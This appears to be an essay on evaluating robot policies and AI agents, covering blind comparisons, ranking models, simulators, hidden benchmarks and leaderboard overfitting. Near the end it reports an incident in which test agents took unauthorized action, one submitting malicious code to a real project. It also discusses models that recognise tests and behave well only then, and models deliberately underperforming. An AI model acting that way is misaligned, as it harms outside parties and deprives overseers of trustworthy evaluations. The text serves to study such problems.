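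The second figure estimates how often the policy succeeds when the hardware works. It is right only if the breakdowns had nothing to do with the policy or the difficulty of the run. A breakdown caused by a cable that was already loose might meet that condition, but if a motor overheated on the steepest part of the course, leaving out that run makes the remaining set easier than the full one. With working hardware, the policy would have finished between seven and nine of these ten runs, depending on how the two interrupted runs would have ended.

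Excluding breakdowns can also give the worse policy a higher score. A second policy that finished seven of ten runs and fell in the other three without breaking anything would score 70% under either rule. The first policy also finishes seven runs but breaks the robot in two others, and it scores 87.5% if those two don't count.

A developer can use the incomplete runs without guessing how they would have ended, by calculating falls and breakdowns per kilometer walked. Say the course is 100 meters long, the fall came after 40 meters, and the breakdowns came after 60 and 80. The robot walked 880 meters in total, with one fall and two breakdowns, or about 1.1 falls and 2.3 breakdowns per kilometer. The fall rate is still reliable only if the breakdowns were unrelated to the risk of falling. But it includes all the distance the robot walked, and the separate breakdown rate shows that hardware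 is this robot's bigger problem.

The developers should decide what counts as a breakdown before the first run, because afterward they may be tempted to blame a bad result on the hardware. If they repeat a run after a repair, they should report it as a new run and say what they replaced. A repaired robot may walk differently than it did before, as with the makeshift leg repair in Cully and colleagues' experiments.

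## Blind comparisons of general-purpose robot policies

Most of the robots in the earlier tests only had to get across the ground, but a general-purpose robot policy has to do what a person asks with whatever objects are in the room. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements, often for a single arm. A test with 50 objects, 30 rooms and 20 instructions has 30,000 combinations, so no single course can represent the conditions of deployment. Evaluators can only sample these combinations and then have to compare results from scenes that have little in common.

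### Changes of appearance, instruction and motion

Evaluators also need a way to describe how a test differs from a familiar task. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies changes to a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", by what they affect. A change is visual if the robot's first camera images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioral if an expert would have to move the robot differently.

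| Change to "put carrot on plate" | Visual | Semantic | Behavioral |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tablecloth | Yes | No | No |
| "Put the orange object on the plate" | No | Yes | No |
| Heavier carrot that looks the same | No | No | Yes |
| Carrot in a different place | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Put carrot in sink" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zucchini instead of a carrot | Yes | Yes | Yes |

There are seven possible combinations, which Gao and colleagues divide into 22 narrower axes, such as camera viewpoint or rephrased instructions. Changing one thing at a time helps locate a weakness. If a robot fails after someone rewords the instruction, its arm control is probably not at fault. In over 1,600 real trials on 14 of the axes, the team found that openly available VLAs often struggled with semantic changes, despite pretraining on internet-scale language data.

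The taxonomy classifies the kind of change but doesn't measure its size, so a slightly darker tablecloth and a nearly dark room both count as visual changes. It also compares the test with a base task rather than with the training data. If the training data already included zucchinis, the last row of the table involves little distribution shift.

### How RoboArena compares two policies

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, let the evaluators choose the tasks. Seven universities took part, all with the same type of robot arm, and each comparison went as follows:

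1. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and gives the evaluator only their network addresses.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction.
3. The evaluator runs one policy, restores the scene as closely as possible, and runs the other.
4. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice.

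Developers cannot tune a policy to the next task because nobody has invented it yet. Evaluators don't know which policies they are testing, so they cannot pick a task that favors one of them. Both policies in a comparison face the same scene, so a difficult scene affects both, much as a difficult course in LAGR also slowed the baseline code.

The blinding could fail when a team both submits a policy and evaluates policies. Developers run their policies on their own servers, and the robot connects to them over the internet, so the team could notice requests arriving at its server and work out that its policy was controlling the robot.

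Teams have a reason to do both, since each comparison they run earns them a credit for one of their own policy. But *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a commentary on RoboArena and similar projects, reports that some volunteer teams often did not complete all the evaluations assigned to them. Random gaps would not bias the scores, but if a team abandons comparisons that its own policy is losing, the policy's score rises, just as a robot's success rate rises when its developers exclude breakdowns that the policy caused. The leaderboard now marks policies with few comparisons.

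### From pairs to a ranking

The standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy a strength s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Suppose that three policies have these results:

| Pair | Comparisons | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | A 30, B 20 |
| B and C | 100 | B 80, C 20 |
| A and C | 7 | A 6, C 1 |

Policy A usually beats policy B, but B has the higher overall win rate because most of its comparisons were against the weak policy C. B has won 100 of its 150 comparisons (67%), and A has won 36 of its 57 (63%).

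Fitting the model means finding strengths at which each policy's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If all three were equally strong, A would have 28.5 expected wins, fewer than its actual 36, so its strength must be higher. The strengths that fit are 6 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C, which ranks A first. These strengths give A 50 × 6/10 + 7 × 6/7 = 36 expected wins, and the totals for B and C also match. Leaderboards often convert strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, where A would be 70 points ahead of B and B would be 241 ahead of C.

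The model treats all comparisons as if they took place under the same conditions, but some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose that A succeeds at 80% of tasks of medium difficulty and B at 50%. A alone then succeeds in 40% of comparisons and B alone in 10%, a ratio of 4 to 1. If a harder type of task divides both policies' odds of success by 100, A succeeds 3.8% of the time and B 1%. The ratio is still 4 to 1, but exactly one policy succeeds in only about one comparison in 20, compared with one in two on the medium tasks.

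It matters more that policies have different strengths. If A is better with cups and B with towels, the ranking depends on how often evaluators choose towels. Atreya and colleagues therefore assume a number of hidden groups of tasks (60 by default) and calculate

P(A beats B) = Σ_t ν_t q_At (1 − q_Bt)

where ν_t is the share of tasks in group t, and q_At and q_Bt are the two policies' chances of success in that group. Each chance depends on the policy's general ability, the group's difficulty, and an adjustment for how well that policy suits that group. The program infers all of these from the preferences alone. It still learns the size of each group from the tasks that evaluators happened to choose, so a laboratory that likes folding towels can influence the result.

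### How reliable the rankings are

The first RoboArena study made 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 runs, and the team ranked all seven by average progress. The pairwise ranking was closer to this fuller ranking than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

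This check somewhat favors RoboArena because the fuller ranking used the same tasks as the pairwise one and included the same runs, while the conventional test used different tasks. A ranking from new evaluators in new buildings would have been a more independent standard.

In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores. For instance, both policies might finish the task, but one might need several attempts. Preferences can therefore reflect qualities that a success rate does not measure, though evaluators may disagree about what counts as better.

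RoboArena had grown to 3,883 evaluation sessions by July 2026, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger project that uses up to 30 full-time robot operators instead of volunteers. It made 5,699 comparisons in 41 days at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. It tested five VLAs and three AI agents built on general-purpose models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7). Across 901 comparisons between an agent and a VLA, the agent made more progress in 394, the VLA made more in 265, and the rest were ties.

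Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two random halves and ranked the systems separately on each half. For two types of robot, the two rankings put about 85% of pairs of systems in the same order. For a third, the low-cost SO-101 arm, they matched on only 59% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. A team that had tested the SO-101 at half of the sites could easily have published a different ranking.

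The team also reports that random subsets of the comparisons reached 90% agreement with the final ranking after about 1,123 comparisons, and 95% after 4,755. These numbers are less informative because the subsets come from the same data as the final ranking, so they must agree with it completely once they include all the data. The 4,755 comparisons are 83% of the data. Choosing the most uncertain pairs for the next comparison reached 90% agreement after 400 to 500 comparisons.

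The rankings also changed when developers could train the policies for specific tasks. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five VLAs without extra training, but first after each policy had trained on 100 demonstrations of each test task. The two rankings used different tasks and measures, so the reversal has several possible causes. Still, a zero-shot ranking is a poor guide for a buyer who plans to train the robot for a particular job.

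### What a network of testers gains and loses

A network of testers can sample many more conditions than one hidden course. RoboArena's 612 comparisons covered dozens of scenes and hundreds of instructions. Scenes in the same laboratory share a robot, lighting and an evaluator's habits, so the comparisons are not all independent, but they still support broader claims than tests on a single course. Secrecy is also easier to keep, because a leaked RoboArena scene reveals little about the next one, whereas organizers have to replace a hidden course if it leaks.

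The organizers lose control over difficulty. DARPA could set the height of LittleDog's obstacles, but RoboArena's evaluators decide how hard to make a task, and they may avoid tasks at which every policy would fail. In *RoboColosseum*, where evaluators rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10, the systems succeeded in 30.7% of runs on tasks rated 1 to 4 and in 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10. An overall success rate would therefore depend heavily on the mix of tasks.

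Nguyen and colleagues use these ratings as a starting estimate of difficulty and correct them with the results. A task was probably easier than its rating if both policies succeed, and harder if both fail. This makes the ranking fairer, but a ranking does not show whether the best policy is good enough to use. One VLA, MolmoAct2, scored higher than the other four in all six task categories, yet its success rates ranged from 6% to 13%.

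Comparisons in improvised scenes are also hard to repeat. DARPA could keep a LittleDog board and test next year's software on it, but nobody can exactly rebuild a kitchen scene that an evaluator improvised in 2025. To compare policies from different years, the organizers have to keep old ones running so that new ones can compete against them. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir et al., 2026) regains some repeatability by using simulated copies of real scenes, where people can still judge pairs of policies and the team can deliberately change textures or object positions.

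RoboArena also cannot easily show why a policy fails, because many things change between comparisons. Atreya and colleagues recommend running smaller, controlled tests alongside it. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a way to keep such tests practical on real robots. Its software models performance across combinations of camera views, instruction wordings, object positions and table heights, then picks the combination that should provide the most new information.

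### A controlled study of large behavior models

The Toyota Research Institute ran a more controlled study of large behavior models, its name for policies trained on demonstrations of many different tasks. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned it for individual tasks, and compared it with policies each trained from scratch on a single task.

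Testers ran the policies in random order from the same starting arrangement of objects, without knowing which one was running. To restore the arrangement, they overlaid a picture of the desired scene on the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched. Each policy normally had 50 real or 200 simulated runs per task and condition, for a total of about 1,800 real runs and over 47,000 simulated ones.

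The team compared success rates with a sequential test, which let them check the results after each pair of runs while still limiting the risk of a false difference to 5%. With an ordinary test, checking repeatedly and stopping at a favorable moment raises that risk. When there were three policies, the team divided the 5% among the three pairs of policies, or about 1.7% each.

The table shows on how many tasks the fine-tuned model had a significantly higher success rate than the single-task policy.

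| Tasks | Normal conditions | Under distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, included in pretraining | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Simulated and simple, not in pretraining | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Simulated and complex, not in pretraining | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Real and complex, not in pretraining | 2 of 5 | – |

Success rates fell on most tasks under distribution shift, but in the first row the fine-tuned model's advantage grew. If the two policies were equally good, the tests would produce at most 0.8 false differences on average across 16 tasks, so chance can't explain ten significant differences. On the complex tasks, the number of significant differences fell from three to one, probably because success rates were too low to leave much to compare. When the team measured how many steps of each task the robot completed, the fine-tuned model was significantly better on four of the five complex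 simulated tasks under both conditions.

The simulated shifts mostly changed lighting, textures and camera settings, so the results are mainly evidence about visual changes in Gao and colleagues' sense. The "unseen" tasks were new only to the pretraining. The team fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of each one before testing it, so the results show how well pretraining prepares a policy to learn a new task, not how well the policy performs it zero-shot.

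Barreiros and colleagues chose the kinds of shift for their real-robot tests after informally trying many of them on earlier models. They preferred shifts that were easy to set up and avoided those that caused failure from a large share of starting arrangements, because such tests make it hard to tell which policy is better. This is a sensible way to compare policies, but the shifts were chosen too selectively for the success rates to predict performance in deployment. The team also found an error in how it had scaled some of the pretraining data. A smaller check in simulation suggested that the error had made the pretrained model worse under shift but had little effect under normal conditions.

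With 50 runs, the confidence interval for a success rate is generally 20 to 30 percentage points wide, according to Barreiros and colleagues. They warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. Their own intervals apply to one trained copy of each policy and exclude variation from retraining. They released the outcome of every run as a public dataset (2026), so others can repeat the analysis.

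### Testing inside a learned video simulator

A learned simulator, or world model, could make varied tests easier to run and repeat. It is a network trained on videos to predict what the robot's cameras would record after each movement. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team adapted the video generator Veo 2 for this purpose. The policy outputs movements based on a starting image, the simulator generates the images that would follow, and the policy uses those to produce its next movements. After eight seconds of simulated time, a person judges whether the robot succeeded.

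The team checked the simulator against more than 1,600 real trials. For eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, the simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. This can happen because a constant error doesn't change the correlation. If the real success rates are 30%, 50% and 70% and the simulator predicts 10%, 30% and 50%, the correlation is 1, although every prediction is 20 points too low.

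To test distribution shift, the team edited the starting scene with an image generator, then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to pick up would reduce performance the most, a new background less, and extra objects on the table the least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but this is limited evidence because it rests on only four kinds of change. With unfamiliar objects, all the policies had low success rates, and the simulator's predictions distinguished between them less well.

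The videos can also show how a policy fails. Instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, the simulated robot reached for a more familiar banana. The team also used edited scenes to look for unsafe behavior that would be dangerous to provoke on a real robot, and reproduced some of that behavior on hardware.

Later simulators make different errors. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both simulators made the tasks easier than in reality. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that baseline models often showed a robot completing a task after it had failed to grasp the object, which inflated the weakest policies' scores most. A reference model in *PrimeSim* (2026) instead underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. *PrimeSim*'s own simulator ranked all eight policies correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points. But *PrimeSim* and *DreamTrue* compared their predictions with a conventional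 physics simulator, so their accuracy on real robots is less certain.

A simulator's very high correlation with real results may come from an easier test. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six RoboArena policies, but its simulator only had to predict the results of movements that each policy had already chosen. When a policy instead responds to generated images, one wrong image can lead to a wrong movement, and the errors can build up. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested policies this way, and some of its simulators ranked Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their order on real robots.

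Conventional physics simulation remains an alternative. NVIDIA reports that policy rankings in its *RoboLab* simulation correlate strongly with those in RoboArena. Developers have to build each object and its physical properties by hand, but a tester can then set those properties exactly. A tester who edits the starting image for a video simulator cannot control properties that are invisible to a camera. For example, a heavy carrot and a light one can look the same, so the tester cannot specify which one the robot will lift.

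## Hidden tests for language-model agents

A language-model agent combines a language model with software that lets it act, for example by running code, editing files or clicking on web pages. Testing one does not break hardware, and every agent can start from an exact copy of the same task, whereas RoboArena's evaluators had to put objects back by hand. But such tasks also leak easily. A model can memorize a task and its solution from its training text, and a developer can write the solution into the agent's software.

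### Matching the holdout to the claim

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) propose that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out material should differ from what its developers could train on. They define four levels of generality and check 17 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) against these levels. The last column of the table adds a rough equivalent for a walking robot.

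| Claim about the agent | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did | For a walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves one fixed kind of problem, such as US grade-school math | New problems of the same kind | 1 of 1 | New staircases from the same generator |
| Does one task under changing conditions, such as booking flights after the website's layout changes | Examples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 | Stairs taller than any in training |
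| Does any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 | A new terrain class |
| Works in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 | A job other than walking |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks passed, even though Kapoor and colleagues gave credit to developers who merely planned a suitable holdout. Seven had no holdout and no stated plan to add one.

Their main example is WebArena, which has 812 tasks on copies of six websites. At the time, the leading agent, STeP, completed 35.8% of them, over 10 percentage points more than the next best. STeP's developers had hard-coded rules for WebArena's tasks. To find a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for instance, STeP added "/user/" and the person's name to the site's address. The rule fails if the site changes its address format, and a long task may depend on many such rules. If each of 20 rules has a 2% chance of being out of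 date, a task that needs all of them fails about a third of the time.

STeP's developers wanted to solve tasks known in advance, so their choice made sense for them. But a company would be mistaken to read the score as evidence about web tasks in general, and WebArena had no unseen tasks that could have corrected the mistake. Kapoor and colleagues hold benchmark designers responsible for this, because designing one test without shortcuts is easier than inspecting every agent that takes it.

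Some tests from 2025 and 2026 come closer to meeting the rule. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) keeps its scored visual puzzles private, so it can support a claim about puzzles of that kind. InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, holds out a recent discovery. Agents try to find a new machine-learning technique, and the test compares their best result with that of a human-written paper the models had never seen. The agents achieved at most 15% of the paper's improvement. The test meets the rule for one kind of research, but so far it compares the agents with only one paper.

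Claims that an agent can handle every domain remain the hardest to test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 domains, from chip design to law. But the list of domains is public, so developers know what to train for. Even if the domains were hidden, the sample would be small. Success in both of two held-out domains would support a lower bound of only 22% on the share of domains an agent can handle.

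A benchmark's quality also depends on more than its holdouts. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that the research group Epoch AI had recently examined eight benchmarks, verifying one and finding three flawed. The other four had published too little information for a verdict.

### ARC-AGI-3's public and private games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks and competitions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions, by trying things, and then complete a series of increasingly difficult levels.

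The Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a measure of novelty that would have been useful for terrain tests. The designers ask whether a single program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs combined. If so, the games are probably too similar. Researchers who hold out terrain types have no such common measure, so each team decides for itself whether a narrow pallet is new.

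The other rule excludes impossible games, so an AI system can't fail because a game has no solution. Ten members of the public try each game, and the designers keep it only if at least two of them complete every level the first time they play. DARPA would have needed a very skilled operator to show that a LittleDog board could be crossed.

The Foundation divides the games into three sets:

| Set | Games | Who runs the systems | Scores by December 2026 |
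|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Anyone, with self-reported scores | 100% is possible by replaying human moves |
| Semi-private | 55 | The Foundation, through each company's online interface | Claude Fable 5.2: 81.2% in the standard setup; GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% in the standard setup, 100% with an adapter |
| Fully private | 55 | Competition organizers, without internet access | 72.56% for the winner, Tufa Labs |

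The December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The middle set is semi-private because its games must pass through the servers of the company whose model is playing, where they could leak. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) gives the same reason for the name in an earlier version of the benchmark. The Foundation never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard, and it published a program that replays human moves to show that a perfect score on the public set means little.

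The private games are deliberately harder than the public ones and use largely different mechanics. This makes them a stronger test of generalization, but a lower score on them would reflect their difficulty as well as their novelty.

On each level, the score is

(actions a typical person needed / actions the AI needed)²

with a small bonus for beating the person, and later levels count for more. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. Like LAGR's baseline-normalized speed, the ratio corrects for levels that take everyone longer. The baseline here is a person who finished the level, so the Foundation never has to divide by the speed of a system that got stuck.

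Very different agents can still get the same score. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62.7% in the standard setup. An agent could get about the same score by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the person, or by matching the person's action count on some levels and never finishing the rest.

### The software around the model

In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores have risen since then, partly because of changes in the test setup.

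A harness is the software that passes a game to a model and returns its moves. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported results for GPT-5.6 Sol with a different harness, which kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. With this harness, the model solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

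The Foundation later began to report both kinds of result. Its standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes down. A "provider adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, using features designed by the model's developer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

The standard harness gives a fairer comparison of models under identical conditions, while the adapter is closer to how a customer might use the model. In robotics terms, the policy under test is the model plus its harness, so a team that replaces the harness after the test has a different policy, even if the model stays the same.

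A harness can also overfit. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another. A developer who published only the first result could have claimed to have solved the problem of unfamiliar games.

Competition entries tested on the fully private set are usually specialized systems. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that tests guesses about a game's rules by making short series of moves. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files, so it can continue after its working memory fills up. The developers don't train the model on the test games, so any adaptation happens during play, as with RMA's walking policy. But the system was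 built for these games, so its score supports a narrower claim than a similar score from a general-purpose model.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter, so it finished every level of all 55 games, unless the score was rounded up. If the games were a random sample of what the Foundation's designers produce, this would support a lower bound of about 95% on the share of further games it could finish. The result gives no such bound for office software or customer service. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

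### Epoch's test on its own work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do themselves, rather than tasks designed as tests, and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of employees. No model met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

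*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmark scores and real work can diverge. Benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for them. An index can also hide differences by averaging. For example, in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which covers the previous versions of both models, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

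The 17-point gap between the models is based on few tasks. An October round of the test had 11 tasks, and the two earlier models tied at 65%. If the November round was the same size, the gap would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if its standard deviation across tasks was below about 25 points. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on Kan and colleagues' GDPx, which has 206 tasks. Both rankings could be right, because the two tests cover different kinds of work.

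Epoch's design gives good evidence of how well models do work at Epoch. The staff already knew what a usable result looks like, and they could include tasks that a program can't grade. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Hand grading depends on the graders' impartiality, which testers can protect by hiding which model produced which result, as in RoboArena's blind comparisons.

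The results are weaker evidence about deployment elsewhere, such as at a law firm, where the tasks and standards are different. A test of finished work can also underestimate a model, because one that falls short of an employee's standard may still be useful to an employee who corrects its drafts. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success rate on difficult programming problems from 0% to over 86%. The test can overestimate a model too, since one that produces an excellent report under test conditions may do worse over months of work in which it has to build on its own earlier mistakes.

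### How a hidden test wears out

Publication is the most obvious way for a test to lose its value. InnovationEval works only for models that have not trained on the paper it uses for comparison. That paper is public, so the test will need a different paper for later models.

A test can also become less useful even if every item stays secret, if developers train on enough similar items. The Foundation believes that this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. A developer can have a model invent and solve new puzzles in the same style, check the solutions automatically, and train on the correct ones. After millions of puzzles, the hidden ones are no longer very different from those in training.

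In one test, Google's Gemini 3 received puzzles as grids of numbers, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colors. Yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching the benchmark's color code. Outdoor terrain tests also become less useful as held-out tests when simulators start to include boulder fields.

Repeated submission wears out a test even if nobody trains on anything similar. Suppose that a test has 100 items and that every submission has a true success rate of 50%. A single score then has a standard deviation of

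√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is

50% + 1.87 × 5% ≈ 59%

although none of the submissions is better than the others. On 100 fresh items, the winner would be expected to score 50% again.

| Submissions | Expected best score, 100 items | Expected best score, 1,000 items |
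|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 56% | 52% |
| 20 | 59% | 53% |
| 100 | 63% | 54% |

Real submissions are rarely independent. Twenty versions of one agent tend to succeed on the same items, which reduces the inflation from selecting the best score. Even so, Kapoor and colleagues found that many published scores were higher than the best of their five attempts to reproduce them. An ordinary run of the same system would beat all five only about one time in six. Selection is a likely reason for the higher scores, though they also found scoring errors.

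There are many opportunities for selection. According to Faisal, 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions to the two 2026 ARC Prize competitions, or about 12 per team.

### Limiting what developers learn from each attempt

A developer who adapts to the scores can do much better than choosing the luckiest attempt. Suppose that all 100 items have yes-or-no answers and that an entrant knows nothing about them:

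1. The entrant submits 100 random sets of answers and notes which ones score above 50%.
2. For every set that scores below 50%, the entrant reverses all the answers, so that it would score above 50%.
3. For each item, the entrant submits the answer that most of these sets now give.

Each set contains a little information about the right answers, and the vote combines it. The final submission would get about 79% of the items right on average, even if the entrant had no ability to solve them. Rounding the scores would hardly help, because the entrant only needs to know whether each score was above or below half.

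*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that publishes a new score only if a submission beats the entrant's previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. Most of the random sets would then leave the published score unchanged, so the entrant could not tell which ones to reverse. Blum and Hardt prove that the published scores stay accurate even if entrants adapt to them, and their method also worked on real submissions from a competition.

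The margin has to be larger than ordinary luck, which makes a leaderboard with few items insensitive to real improvements. In the example with 20 equally good submissions, suppose the first scores exactly 50%. The chance that at least one of the other 19 beats it by luck is about 94% with a margin of 5 points and about 29% with a margin of 10, but the larger margin would also exclude a real improvement of 8 points. With 10,000 items, a single score has a standard deviation of half a point, so a submission would almost never beat a margin of 2 points by luck.

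An entrant can also get around the limit by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts and to the inverse cube of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about eight times as many items.

Limited feedback, which DARPA also used for LittleDog's B boards, slows the wear but gives developers less help in finding out what went wrong.

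### When a model recognizes a test

A walking policy cannot distinguish a test board from a hillside with the same shape and grip. A language model, however, processes instructions, file names and web pages, and its training text may include descriptions of AI tests. It may therefore detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would for a customer. Hiding the test items from developers doesn't prevent this, because even a task the model has never seen can contain signs of a test, such as a company with no history or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave.

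Gemini 3 used the right color code on a puzzle benchmark, which suggests that a model can recognize a familiar benchmark from its format alone. On puzzles, recognition mainly helps the model find an answer. It matters more in tests of whether a model will break rules, because a model that recognizes the test may behave well only while being tested.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows how hard such behavior is to interpret. In July 2026, during a routine test of cyber skills, some agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had open internet access and that AISI had disabled some safety filters to see what the models could do if misused. One model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project. AISI says no harm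 resulted.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI replayed the scenario with variations. One possible explanation for the attack was that the model thought the target was part of the exercise. But telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This is evidence against a simple misunderstanding, but it doesn't rule one out, because a model that suspects it is being tested may not believe what it is told.

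Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often said that they were being tested. Their training may have made them less willing to attack, or they may have held back because they suspected a test. The lower rate fits both explanations, and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

A small calculation shows how recognition can distort a result. Write r for the share of test runs in which the model recognizes the test, t for its rate of misconduct in those runs, and u for its rate in the others. The tester observes

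r × t + (1 − r) × u

If a model recognizes 80% of test runs as tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the rest, the tester observes misbehavior in 2% of all test runs. In deployment, where there are fewer signs of a test, the rate could be close to 10%.

A clean record is also weaker evidence if the model recognizes the test. If 299 runs without misconduct were a fair sample of deployment, they would support an upper bound of 1% on the misconduct rate. If the model recognized the test in 80% of them, only about 60 runs would be informative, and the bound would rise to about 5%. The tester usually doesn't know how often the model recognized the test.

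### What realistic hidden tests can and cannot settle

A model's awareness that it is being tested distorts tests of ability much less. A model that can finish 55 unfamiliar games can do so whether or not it knows it is being tested. However, a capable model could deliberately do badly, and a poor harness can hold it back, as the standard one did with GPT-6 Astra. A high score on a well-hidden test is therefore strong evidence that a model has an ability, while a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one.

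Misconduct in a test is also informative, even if the test cases are not a representative sample. AISI found that a leading model would attack a real software project under some conditions. Developers can look for the cause of the failure, and testers can rerun the same case after each change to the model.

Testers can make a model less likely to recognize a test by making the test resemble ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's tests in a simulated coding deployment, where a model works as it might for a real employer. Testers can also vary one cue at a time, as AISI did with the identity of the target. If a model behaves the same way whether a scenario looks staged or genuine, its behavior is less likely to be explained by its recognizing the test.

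Hidden tests are hardest to rely on when the results are good, because a well-behaved model and a model that reliably recognizes tests would both produce a clean record. More realistic scenarios help, but nobody can confirm that they are realistic enough without knowing how the model behaves when it is certain that nobody is testing it. The problem may also grow, since more capable models are likely to notice smaller flaws in a scenario.

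Rare failures would be a problem even if no model recognized a test. Suppose an agent handles a million tasks a day and causes serious damage in one task out of 10,000, or 100 times a day. A hidden test of 1,000 realistic tasks would miss the problem about 90% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 clean runs, drawn from the same tasks that customers assign.
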